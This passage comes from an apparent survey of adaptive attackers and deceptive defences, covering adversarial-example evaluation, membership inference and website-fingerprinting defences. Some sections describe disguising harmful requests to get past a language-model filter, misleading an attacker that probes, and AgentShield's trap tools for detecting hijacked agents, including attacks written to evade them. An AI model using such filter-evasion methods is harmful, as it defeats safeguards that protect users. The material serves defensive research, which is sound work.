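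Confusing the attacker doesn't always help the defender either. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models attackers that tend to choose the targets they value most but sometimes choose others, with a parameter that ranges from random choice to perfect choice. The defender fared worst against a moderately confused attacker. This can happen when a confused attacker chooses targets that matter more to the defender than to itself, but not in a zero-sum game like Kouam and Rass's, where any mistake by the attacker benefits the defender.

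### Misleading an attacker that probes

Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025), in *Concealment of Intent*, study an attacker that disguises a harmful request to a language model by combining it with a skill, such as writing a poem or a metaphor. A filter inspects the request and the response, and has probability a(i, s) of catching request i when it is disguised with skill s. The filter's capacity is limited, so these probabilities sum to at most c. The attacker probes the system to find which skill works best for each request, then uses it.

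Without deception, the defender should make the filter equally accurate on every skill, so that there is no weak point to find. With I equally likely requests and S skills, the attacker then succeeds with probability

1 − c/(S × I)

The paper also gives a formula for requests that are not equally likely, but the formula overstates the attacker's success because the defender could do better by concentrating on the most common requests.

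Suppose that, for each request, the defender makes its defence look weak against one skill, for example by accepting the disguised request and returning a harmless, useless answer. The attacker chooses that skill, and the defender puts its whole capacity there. The attacker's success falls to 1 − c/I, provided c is no larger than I. Wu and colleagues prove that a misled attacker never does better than one facing the evenly spread filter, as long as c is no larger than S. With ten requests, ten skills and a capacity of 5, the attacker's success falls from 95% to 50%, because the defender uses none of its capacity on the nine skills that the attacker won't use.

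An attacker that works out the deception can use any of those nine skills and succeed every time. In the example, the defender loses 5 percentage points if this happens and gains 45 if the attacker is fooled, so the deception helps on average whenever the attacker has more than a 10% chance of being fooled. In general, the threshold is 1/S.

The theorem assumes that the attacker trusts its probes, which is doubtful. The probing stage of the paper's attack counts refusals, and the defender can easily fake that count. An attacker could instead check whether the answers are useful. Wu and colleagues scored their attacks this way, using GPT-4.1 as a rater that agreed with human judges 89% of the time. An attacker with the same rater would find that the supposed weak point produced only useless answers. To fool this attacker, the defender would have to give real help during the probing.

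The researchers themselves sent the attacker to the best-defended combinations, so the experiment measured how much the deception helps if it works, not whether it would work. Success, meaning a useful answer that got past the filter, fell by between 40.4% and 71.1%, depending on the model. On GPT-4 it fell from 52% of attempts to about 31%. But an attacker that distrusted its probes could spread its attempts evenly over all the skills, which succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4 in a separate test. That would recover about half of the lost success without any retraining.

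### Misleading an attacker that learns

Other deceptions target the attacker's learning. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, simulated a network of five agents, each of which can wait, defend itself or reset. In one scenario, one agent was real and four were decoys. To work out which agent to attack, the attacker watched 500 recordings of 500 steps each and used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

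The defender chose the behaviour that maximised its reward plus a bonus of β times the squared difference from its normal behaviour. With β = 0, an attacker that used a neural network found the real agent in all 100 runs. With β = 0.4, it never did, and the defender kept 98% of its reward. Another version steered the attacker towards a decoy of the defender's choice in all 100 runs and reduced the defender's reward by only 0.05%. In the first version, raising β further to 0.9 made the deception less effective, and the attacker found the real agent in 42 runs.

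This attacker had trained on deceptive behaviour from the beginning, so training it again in the same way would not have helped. It failed because it assumed that the agents were simply pursuing their own rewards. But its success rate was zero, while random guessing would find the real agent 20% of the time, so an attacker that knew about the deception could beat chance by ruling out whichever agent looked most important. An attacker that could see whether it had hit the real agent would also have labels to learn from. Kim and colleagues leave attackers that expect deception to future work.

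In *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how the attacker adapts. They simulated 15 surveillance drones and five "honey drones", which broadcast stronger signals to draw attacks away from the others. The fleet completed over 95% of its tasks against an attacker with a fixed strategy, but fewer against attackers that used game theory or reinforcement learning. In the game-theoretic model, the attacker's uncertainty is e^(−λdN), where N is the number of successful attacks so far, d is how easily the attacker detects deception, and λ sets how fast uncertainty falls. The simulation therefore assumes, rather than measures, that uncertainty falls exponentially as attacks succeed.

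### How quickly does an attacker notice?

A defence that makes an attacker fail more often also gives it evidence that something has changed. Suppose the attacker knows that it used to succeed at rate p, and the defence lowers the rate to q. To test for the change, the attacker keeps a running total, adding ln(q/p) after each success and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) after each failure. With the defence on, the total rises on average by

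KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

per attempt. This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the attacker concludes that there is a defence once the total reaches ln(1/δ), its chance of ever doing so when there is none is at most δ. Detection therefore takes about ln(1/δ)/KL attempts.

With δ = 0.01 the threshold is 4.6. For a fall from 90% to 50%, each success subtracts 0.59 and each failure adds 1.61, so the total rises by 0.51 per attempt on average and reaches the threshold after about nine attempts. Smaller falls take much longer to detect:

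| Success falls from 90% to | KL per attempt | Attempts to detect | Successes prevented by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 9 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 30 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 104 | 10 |
| 88% | 0.0021 | 2,200 | 44 |

For small changes, halving the effect roughly quadruples the time to detection. A weak defence can therefore prevent more attacks in total than a strong one before the attacker notices it. But in the last row the attacker succeeds more than 1,900 times before noticing, so a defence that weak is no use to a defender for whom one success would be a disaster.

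The attacker usually doesn't know when a defence might begin, so it has to run the test continuously. It can then expect a false alarm as often as once every 1/δ attempts, so it would want a smaller δ. Choosing δ = 0.00001 multiplies the times in the table by 2.5. Large effects are still hard to hide. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the fall from 52% to 31% on GPT-4 would be detectable after about 50 attempts at δ = 0.01, and their attack makes 2,000.

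An attacker may notice a defence sooner if it monitors more than its own success rate. An eavesdropper might see packet counts that never occurred before, and an attacker on a power grid can check whether the meter readings still fit its model of the network. *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022) tested three moving target defences that were not designed to be hidden, and the attacker could always detect them once an alarm had triggered them. With a second design stage, the defence was much better hidden and caught just as many attacks. A defence can therefore be both effective and stealthy when the attacker can't see whether its attack has worked.

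Without such feedback, the calculation fails. An eavesdropper on Tor never learns which site a stranger visited, so it can't monitor its success rate on strangers' visits, although it can test its classifier on its own. An agent that has stolen a fake password may not find out that it is fake until somebody tries to use it. If feedback is delayed, the wait grows by the length of the delay, and the attacker may make many more failed attempts in that time.

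Drift causes a different problem, because the calculation assumes the old success rate would have stayed constant without the defence. If an eavesdropper's accuracy is already falling as fast as that of Deng and colleagues' classifier, the eavesdropper can't tell whether a defence has lowered it by another two points. Collecting more results won't help unless the eavesdropper can estimate the drift separately.

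### Attackers that retrain without noticing

Drift also limits the value of stealth, which delays only attackers that wait for a sign of trouble before retraining. An attacker whose accuracy keeps falling has reason to retrain on a schedule, as TrapFlow assumes website fingerprinters do. Each time it retrains on fresh, correctly labelled data, it adapts to whatever defence is in use, even if it has not detected one.

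The protection therefore lasts until the attacker notices it or next retrains. At ten attempts a day, an attacker would need about seven months to detect a fall in its success rate from 90% to 88%, but if it retrained every month, it would adapt within a month. Planted beliefs can outlast scheduled retraining if the attacker's labels or rewards come through the defender, as in HoneyTrap's misleading answers, because retraining then teaches the attacker the false belief again.

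Defenders can argue that even temporary concealment gives them time and makes the attacker do more work. An attacker that suspects deception has to verify all its results, including the genuine ones, and an attacker without a schedule has to monitor its own performance. Researchers can measure some of this benefit. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* points out that two defences may both show no compromises, even if one identifies the attacker on its sixth request and the other only after the attacker has tried an exploit on the real system. Earlier identification leaves a wider margin for error. The value of the extra time depends on how long the defender needs protection.

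The case for concealment is strongest when the defence would still work without it. *AgentShield* (2026) places traps, such as fake tools, among those available to a language-model agent, so that an agent controlled by an outsider reveals the compromise by using one. Its designers wrote 48 attacks to evade the traps, some of which assumed full knowledge of the defence, and ran them 1,728 times in total across four models. One of the two commercial models refused every attack, and the other fell for only 43, all of which were detected. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. Some attacks told the agent that a particular tool was a trap, yet the agents still called the fake tools 87 times. Knowing about the traps was often not enough to avoid them, but a fixed set of 48 attacks shows little about what an attacker trained against the traps could do.

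## How did adaptive attacks become the standard test?

Researchers learned to distrust fixed sets of attacks while studying *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. An altered picture of a truck may still look like a truck to a person, while the classifier labels it a bird. Here the defender owns the classifier and the attacker controls only the image. To find the alteration, the attacker usually computes how the classifier's error would change with each pixel (the *gradient*), changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats.

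By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject the images instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

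One detection method involved retraining the classifier with an extra category for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that did not account for it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the retrained classifier, it succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger.

Another detector ran each image through the network many times, switching off different neurons at random, and rejected the image if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack, because the attack's objective varied too much in scale for the optimiser to follow. They replaced it with an objective that required fooling many fixed random versions of the network at once, and success rose to 98%. A designer who had stopped after the first attack would have concluded that the detector worked fairly well.

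### Why the original tests missed the failures

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had claimed, without proof, that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which are useless for finding adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

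The original tests had mostly used attacks that needed a good gradient. One defence switched off neurons at random, and its designers tested it with a single step along a gradient computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at every step and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small set of fixed patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally "impossible". Sampling new patterns at each step also reduced accuracy to zero.

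Sometimes the designers' own results showed a flaw in their testing. Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, kept 80% accuracy against its designers' full-access attack but only 67% against images made to fool a different model. An attacker with full access could have used those same images, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. A better full-access attack cut accuracy to 30%.

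The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used *adversarial training*, which trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what was claimed. The better known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

In 2019 several of the same researchers collected these lessons in a set of guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against it, and the guidelines record their regret at not having explained this.

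Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using existing techniques, they also broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, almost all of which had passed such tests. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

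One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network, which made the network's output change abruptly when the image changed slightly. Its designers claimed 50% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16%, far below that of adversarial training alone, by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image.

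Twelve defences for language models did little better in 2025. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken, and finds that the surviving defences have serious limits. Adversarial training, for instance, scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### The steps of an adaptive evaluation

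The guidelines and the papers around them describe roughly the following procedure.

1. State the threat model. A testable claim might be 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access and may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues, like Nasr and colleagues later, object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps.

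2. Write the attacker's objective through the whole defended system. If a cleaning step g comes before the classifier f, the attack must target f(g(x)), not f(x). Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ℓ is low only when x′ fools both the classifier and any detector. The constant c balances a small change against a successful one. A lower ℓ should always mean a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence whose designers had rewarded their attack for raising the scores of wrong classes, which it could do by raising every score equally and leaving the answer unchanged.

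3. Replace whatever blocks the optimisation. Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the rounding as normal but compute the gradient as if g had left the image alone, which works because g(x) ≈ x. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

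4. Tune the attack to the defence. The tester varies the step size, the starting point and the number of steps, and also tries attacks that use no gradient. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, the attack needs more.

5. Check that more effort never lowers success. An attacker allowed larger changes can still make small ones, so a fall in success points to a fault in the attack. With unlimited changes it should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the truck with a real bird.

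6. Report the strongest attack on each input. If two attacks each fool the classifier on half of the images, but on different halves, its accuracy is zero, not 50%.

The steps are hard to automate. AutoAttack, the best automated tool in 2020, had been run on four of the thirteen defences and succeeded only partly on two of them, while Tramèr and colleagues' hand-designed attacks broke both completely. The 2019 guidelines warn against following their checklist mechanically, since an ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

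### When the attack is itself a model

Most of these attackers did no training, because the classifier was fixed and they only had to search for a new input x′. An eavesdropper has no input to alter, so its objective in step 2 is to choose the weights θ with which its model makes the fewest errors on d(x), the traffic x after the defence d has disguised it. This requires training on disguised traffic, so a test that skips that training is a static evaluation, even if the model is advanced.

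The other steps also apply here. If more recordings make the retrained attacker less accurate on new traffic, something has gone wrong in training. If the defence is random, the training data should contain many random draws. Otherwise the attacker may learn the quirks of a few draws, as the attack on fixed padding patterns did.

Some attacks on classifiers also involve training. Carlini and Wagner's grey-box attacker trained a substitute model with the same defence on half of the data, then attacked the substitute. For the detector with the extra category, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the defender's model, which the defender had trained on the other half.

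### Privacy defences

*Membership inference*, guessing whether a particular record was in a model's training data, depends from the start on the attacker training models. If the target model was trained on patients with one disease, a correct guess could reveal a patient's diagnosis. In LiRA, a leading method, the attacker trains many *shadow models*, some with the record and some without, measures each one's confidence on that record, and checks which group the target model resembles more. If the target has a defence, the attacker should train the shadow models with it too, so retraining is already part of the attack.

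Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr tested five such defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). They trained 64 models with each defence and put each of 500 test images in the training data of a random half of those models. They then attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. They scored the attack by the share of members it identified while wrongly naming at most 0.1% of non-members.

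Even with this retraining, the standard attack could miss a great deal. The defence HAMP replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the labels in the same order. LiRA, which relies on confidence, identified only 2.1% of members. Aerni and colleagues redesigned the attack to ignore confidence. They showed the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image, recorded which ones it labelled correctly, and trained a small classifier on the pattern. The new attack identified almost three times as many members.

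Averages hid much greater leakage for some records. On undefended models, LiRA identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The researchers trained 20,000 models to establish this. A person whose record leaks is not helped by the fact that other people's records are safe. The researchers illustrate this with an absurd defence that reveals only whether one particular person is in the data. On a large dataset, it would get an almost perfect average score.

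Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so they planted *canaries*, images chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones. The best canary depended on the defence:

| Defence | How it is meant to protect | Canaries | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFKD | The final model trains only on synthetic images | Wrongly labelled images | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning | Most of the training ignores labels | Images unlike the rest of the data | up to 65% |
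| SELENA | The final model learns about each image from models that never saw it | Wrongly labelled images with a near-duplicate | 52.7% |

SELENA fails on these canaries because a model that wasn't trained on one image may have been trained on its near-duplicate, and so passes on the wrong label. DFKD appeared to be the most private of the five defences in the ordinary test but was the second-least private in this one. The attack identified from 2 to more than 50 times as many canaries as ordinary images, depending on the defence.

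Aerni and colleagues also trained models with the standard method for differential privacy, but with so little noise that ε exceeded 10⁸, which is too large to guarantee any privacy. Those models still leaked at least 5.5 times less than the heuristic defences of similar accuracy. These results all come from one dataset, and the 65% figure assumes an attacker who can see inside the model. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that using it to measure privacy leads people to adopt stronger defences than they need.

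### Letting both sides learn

In all of these tests, people designed the attack and the defence stayed fixed. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) call such attacks "adapted" and reserve "self-adaptive" for attacks and defences that adjust their own settings in response to the other side. They model the contest as an *Adversarial Markov Game*, in which the two sides take turns and each has only partial information. As in McMahan and colleagues' model, fixing one side's policy leaves the other with an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, whose solution is a best response to that policy.

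Their attacker can send images to a classifier but sees only the labels it returns. It starts from a picture of, say, a bird and moves it step by step towards a picture of a truck, keeping the label "bird". The starting distance between the two pictures averages 20, and the attacker succeeds if it reduces this to 3 or less within 5,000 queries. The defender watches for queries that resemble earlier suspicious ones and answers them with the second most likely label. Its policy learns how close the resemblance must be to trigger this response. The attacker's policy learns settings such as the step size and, in the later rounds, how to disguise its queries with small changes such as rotations.

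The researchers tried this with two existing attacks, BAGS and HSJA. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier that had no adversarial training, the success rates were:

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | No defence | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Default settings | Default settings | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Default settings | 93% | 85% |
| Default settings | Learning | 0% | 0% |
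| Learning | Trained, then fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning (attacker's best result) | 5% | 23% |

With default settings on both sides, the defence cut HSJA's success rate from 100% to 7%. Once the attacker learned, the rate rose to 85%, recovering 84% of the lost success. BAGS seemed harmless even without a defence, but only because nobody had tuned it. The trained defence did much better against a learning attacker and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point.

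That defence was weaker against an attack it hadn't trained on. OARS, another team's adaptive version of HSJA, succeeded against it 50% of the time, and 5% after the defence had also trained against OARS. Success rates rose and fell as the two sides took turns, then levelled off. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign of equilibrium, but it covers only the settings that the policies could adjust. People still had to invent new kinds of settings, a task the researchers considered too hard to automate.

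### How much a failed attack proves

Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, someone could build a weak defence that stops it. Passing a known test therefore proves little by itself. A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence if the attack was likely to succeed against a flawed one.

Suppose that one in ten proposed defences is sound, and that a quick test would break 20% of the unsound ones. A defence that passes then has a 12% chance of being sound (0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8)), hardly more than before. If a thorough test would break 95% of the unsound ones, a defence that passes it has a 69% chance of being sound (0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)), so almost a third of the defences that pass would still be unsound.

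Testers can't know their test's true detection rate, so they have to argue that it is high. For one of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy from 55% to 37%. They doubted it would fall much further because the defence was simple, showed no sign of obfuscated gradients, and lost only about one more percentage point when they doubled the attack's steps and restarted it from ten random points. For a retrained attacker, the comparable evidence is a plot of its success against the amount of defended data it trained on, where a curve still rising at the end means the tester stopped too early.

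## What happens when eavesdroppers retrain on disguised traffic?

Website-fingerprinting researchers included retraining in their threat model early, because Tor is public software and an eavesdropper can use it to produce correctly labelled disguised traffic at will. *AWA* (Sadeghzadeh, Tajali and Jalili, 2020) therefore treats training on disguised traffic as part of the attack.

It took a better classifier to expose the weakness of WTF-PAD, a defence that adds dummy packets without delaying real ones; retraining the old one would not have been enough. WTF-PAD's designers reported that it cut the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour attack from 92% to 17%. Neural networks later reached about 90% against it, and Tor stopped implementing it. *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) tested five kinds of classifier trained on WTF-PAD traffic. The nearest-neighbour attack was still only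 17% accurate, while the best neural network reached 90%.

### Random targets and secret keys

Adversarial examples fool image classifiers so reliably that they seemed a promising disguise for traffic. Rahman and colleagues adapted a gradient-based method by Carlini and Wagner to add dummy packets to recordings of 83 websites. This increased the traffic by 62%. They then tested three attacks, before and after training them on the disguised recordings:

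| Attack | No defence | Frozen | Retrained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 92% | 2% | 91% | 99% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 98% | 3% | 97% | 99% |
| CUMUL (hand-picked features) | 92% | 31% | 91% | 98% |

The defence was almost perfect against neural networks that had not been retrained, but it lowered the accuracy of retrained ones by only one percentage point. The dummy packets evidently moved the identifying information without removing much of it.

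Rahman and colleagues suspected that following a gradient changes the traffic in much the same way each time, which a classifier can learn. Their own method, Mockingbird, is less predictable:

1. Pick a random pool of recordings from other websites, and choose the one most like the user's traffic as the target.
2. Add dummy packets that make the traffic more like the target.
3. Check the traffic with a classifier, and stop once it names another site and gives the true one a confidence below 1%.
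4. If progress stalls, pick a new target and continue from there.

The classifier only determines when to stop, so its gradient does not affect the path. Attackers trained on Mockingbird traffic identified at most 42% of visits when the targets came from the sites they were monitoring, and at most 62% when the targets came from elsewhere. The overhead was 58%. The simple steps towards each target seem to matter. When Rahman and colleagues replaced them with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation but kept the random targets, the retrained attacker reached 65%, at least 24 percentage points more than against Mockingbird on the same kind of traffic.

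Mockingbird's main drawback is that it needs the complete recording of a visit before it can disguise that visit, so a user would have to rely on recordings of earlier visits. *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, which introduces the Dolos defence, tested this and found that changes computed for one visit protected another visit to the same site only 18% of the time. When Mockingbird had complete recordings, the best retrained attacker in the same paper identified only about 30% of visits, a better result for the defence than the original Mockingbird paper reported.

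Dolos works in real time and adds a secret. For each user and website, it computes in advance a "patch", a sequence of dummy packets that makes the site's traffic resemble another site's to a classifier. The secret determines the patch's length and selects the other site from a collection of 400,000. During a visit, Dolos inserts short pieces of the patch at random positions in the traffic and reverses the direction of a fifth of the dummy packets. An attacker who runs the same code has to use a different secret.

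With the defence adding 30% overhead, attackers that trained on patches made with a single secret of their own were wrong at least 94% of the time. Training on patches made with many secrets was the most effective countermeasure, but the attacker was still wrong 87% of the time. The secret thus works much like a key under Kerckhoffs's principle, protecting traffic even when the attacker knows how the defence works.

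The protection depends on how much a site's patches differ from one secret to the next, because an attacker that trains on enough of them can learn whatever they have in common. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested a similar idea and got a less encouraging result. The real-time version of their defence held an attacker trained with one different secret to 19.5% accuracy. An attacker trained with many secrets reached 49.1%, even though the defence added nearly three times as many dummy packets in that test. A version that sees the whole recording in advance held the same kind of attacker to 25.9%.

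The Dolos tests also gave the attacker only the direction of each packet, not its timing. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) suggests that timing helps the attacker. It tested 11 attacks on traffic from 95 websites, with one of three older defences applied at random to each recording. Deep Fingerprinting, which uses only directions, was right 70.4% of the time. Tik-Tok, which gives the same network timestamps as well as directions, was right 89.1% of the time, and the RF attack, which uses packet counts per time slot, reached 95.8%. Dummy packets disrupt the sequence of directions much more than the timing. The designers of Dolos believe they can extend it to cover timing, but their paper doesn't test this.

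### Adaptive Traffic Camouflage

In September 2026, Worae and colleagues measured retraining in more detail using Adaptive Traffic Camouflage, their defence for internet-connected devices. It divides traffic into ten-second windows. After each window, it estimates how much the packet sizes, timing, volume and directions each reveal about the device. To do this, it replaces one group of features at a time with values from other traffic and measures how far a built-in classifier's confidence falls. It then either leaves the next window's traffic alone or applies one of 17 disguises, such as padding packets, splitting them or briefly holding them back. In the main experiments, the disguises added 5% to 7.5% to the traffic on average and delayed it by less than a millisecond.

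The attackers were five models, three that use summary statistics of each window and two neural networks that read the sequence of packets. Worae and colleagues let the attacker know how the defence works, and defined five regimes:

- **A0**: the attacker trains only on undisguised traffic, and so is frozen.
- **A1**: the attacker also trains on traffic under one unchanging disguise, then faces that disguise.
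- **A2**: the attacker trains from scratch on undisguised traffic plus traffic from whichever defence it will face.
- **A3**: the A2 attacker, with no further training, faces the same adaptive defence after it has made fresh random choices.
- **A4**: a neural network trained on undisguised traffic is updated in stages as disguised traffic arrives.

These are the average macro-F1 scores of the five models on three public datasets, each with six types of device:

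| Dataset | Undisguised | Frozen (A0) | Retrained (A2) | Fresh choices (A3) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 107% |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 50% |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 82% |

The 50% recovery on IoT Sentinel may be due more to a shortage of recordings than to the defence. The attackers had only 178 disguised windows to train on, about half an hour of traffic, compared with 4,500 on each of the other datasets. Worae and colleagues link the low recovery to the variety of disguises. On CIC-IoT-2022, the controller chose the same padding for 75% of windows, which may have made the result easy to learn, while its choices on IoT Sentinel were more varied. But its choices were most varied on UNSW, where the attackers recovered 82%.

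Fresh random choices made no difference because they came from the same policy, whose general pattern the attacker had already learned. Dolos also makes random choices on each visit, but its secret determines which distribution they come from, and the attacker has no labelled examples from that distribution. To get a similar benefit, Adaptive Traffic Camouflage would have to change its policy over time, as Worae and colleagues suggest for future work.

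Attackers that retrain on disguised traffic can recover quickly. Cui and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers that learn continually, and A4 is a small test of this kind, using only the two neural networks. On CIC-IoT-2022, their average score rose from 0.821 to 0.898 after they retrained on about a third of the disguised traffic (about 1,500 windows, or just over four hours), and hardly changed after that. On IoT Sentinel, which had much less disguised traffic, the average rose unevenly from 0.731 to 0.771 by the end. On UNSW it rose only from 0.793 to 0.807, because the disguise had barely lowered the networks' scores. One of them, a Transformer, scored 0.804 on undisguised UNSW traffic and 0.799 on disguised traffic without any retraining.

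Worae and colleagues also compared their controller with simpler defences, including one that chose disguises at random and one that always used the same disguise. A static evaluation would have given bad advice about which to use:

- On CIC-IoT-2022, the controller looked clearly best against frozen attackers, with a score of 0.796 against 0.844 to 0.880 for the others. After retraining, attackers scored between 0.916 and 0.928 against all of them.
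- On UNSW, random choice looked worst, at 0.781. After retraining, attackers scored 0.796 against it and 0.834 against the controller.
- On IoT Sentinel, the single disguise looked slightly better than the controller, at 0.665 against 0.687. After retraining, the controller was better, at 0.791 against 0.823.

An attacker can also use details that the defence doesn't systematically hide, such as protocols and port numbers. When Worae and colleagues gave the models these details, the retrained attackers scored 0.898 on IoT Sentinel, close to the 0.911 they scored without a defence. Much of the protection that had survived retraining on that dataset therefore depended on the attacker ignoring these details.

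### When both sides retrain

In these experiments the defence stayed fixed while the attacker learned. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NETGUISE*, let both sides learn. Their learned attacker is a censor that tries to recognise a blocked application from the first 30 packets of a connection. The defender is a user whose software pads and delays those packets to imitate a particular application that the censor allows. (The paper calls the user the adversary.)

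The imitation worked 82.4% of the time at first. After four rounds in which the censor and the user's software both retrained, it worked 43.5% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the best rival method. The censor gained less with each round. Retraining on both sides didn't restore the censor's original accuracy within those four rounds.

A small redesign helped the censor more. When the censor watched 100 packets instead of 30, and the user's software still altered only the first 30, the imitation succeeded just 26.1% of the time. Watching more packets delays the censor's decision and takes more memory for each connection. The user's software could presumably respond by altering more packets, but the experiment did not allow this.

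These figures are better than a user could expect in practice, because the software saw all 30 packets before deciding how to change any of them. When it had to decide packet by packet, as it would on a live connection, its average success rate even before the censor retrained was 33.2% on the same dataset and 5.6% on a dataset of mobile traffic.

### Poisoning the attacker's training data

TrapFlow, by Liang and colleagues, instead tries to make retraining harmful to the attacker. It borrows the idea of a *backdoor*. If training examples with a particular label contain a distinctive pattern, called the trigger, a model may learn to give that label to anything that contains the trigger.

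The trigger here consists of bursts of dummy packets sent towards the user. The defender adds it to the traffic of one web page, such as Google's home page. An attacker who visits that page to collect training data records the trigger too and labels the recording "Google", which trains the classifier to associate the trigger with Google. The defender doesn't need to tamper with any labels. When the defender then adds the trigger to users' visits to other pages, the classifier misclassifies them as visits to Google.

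The trigger has to be conspicuous enough for a classifier to learn, but variable enough that the attacker can't remove it. TrapFlow places seven bursts at random points in each visit. A small neural network, trained to make the disguised sequence as different as possible from the original, sets the length of each burst based on the traffic so far.

On recordings of 95 websites, TrapFlow reduced the RF attack's accuracy from 99% to 6%, while adding 74% more data and no delay. With FRONT, which had a similar overhead, the attack was still 97% accurate. A lighter version of TrapFlow reduced RF's accuracy to 17% with only 15% more data. In a prototype on the live Tor network, RF's accuracy was 6.6%, but the overhead rose to about 100%.

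The trigger also lowers the accuracy of a classifier that was not trained on it. In a version that used the whole recording to choose the trigger's positions, a frozen RF attack was right 17.1% of the time and a retrained one 4.7%. Recovery was therefore about −15%, meaning the attacker would have done better not to retrain.

### Does drift force the attacker into the trap?

Liang and colleagues argue that attackers must eventually collect new recordings because of *drift*, the gradual loss of accuracy as websites and the network change. Those recordings will contain the trigger. On this argument, TrapFlow gives limited protection at first and stronger protection once the attacker updates its model.

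Drift weakens the case for any traffic defence that works only on attackers that never retrain. It can also make a defence less effective, since a patch computed for last month's version of a website may not suit this month's. But in a test of Dolos, the same patch stayed in use for 42 days. The attacker trained on fresh disguised traffic on each test day and was still wrong more than 93% of the time.

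Drift makes the attacker retrain, but TrapFlow also needs the trigger to appear in the attacker's recordings of the target page and not in those of other pages. In the experiments, the defender added the trigger only to the target page's training recordings, but in deployment, according to the same paper, the defence adds it to all traffic from every protected site. An attacker that visited those sites through the defended network would record the trigger under every label, so the trigger would not help distinguish one page from another.

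To keep the trap working, the network would have to treat the attacker's visits differently from everyone else's. TrapFlow runs at Tor's last relay because only that relay can identify the page a user is visiting. But the relay can't tell who the user is, so TrapFlow can't single out the attacker.

Liang and colleagues reply that the trigger's random positions make it hard for a model to learn how it looks on any one site, and that retraining strengthens its link to the target label. The second claim holds only while the other labels lack the trigger. They tested four countermeasures:

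- cutting packets out at random
- filtering out suspicious recordings
- training for longer
- fine-tuning the poisoned model on a small amount of undisguised traffic

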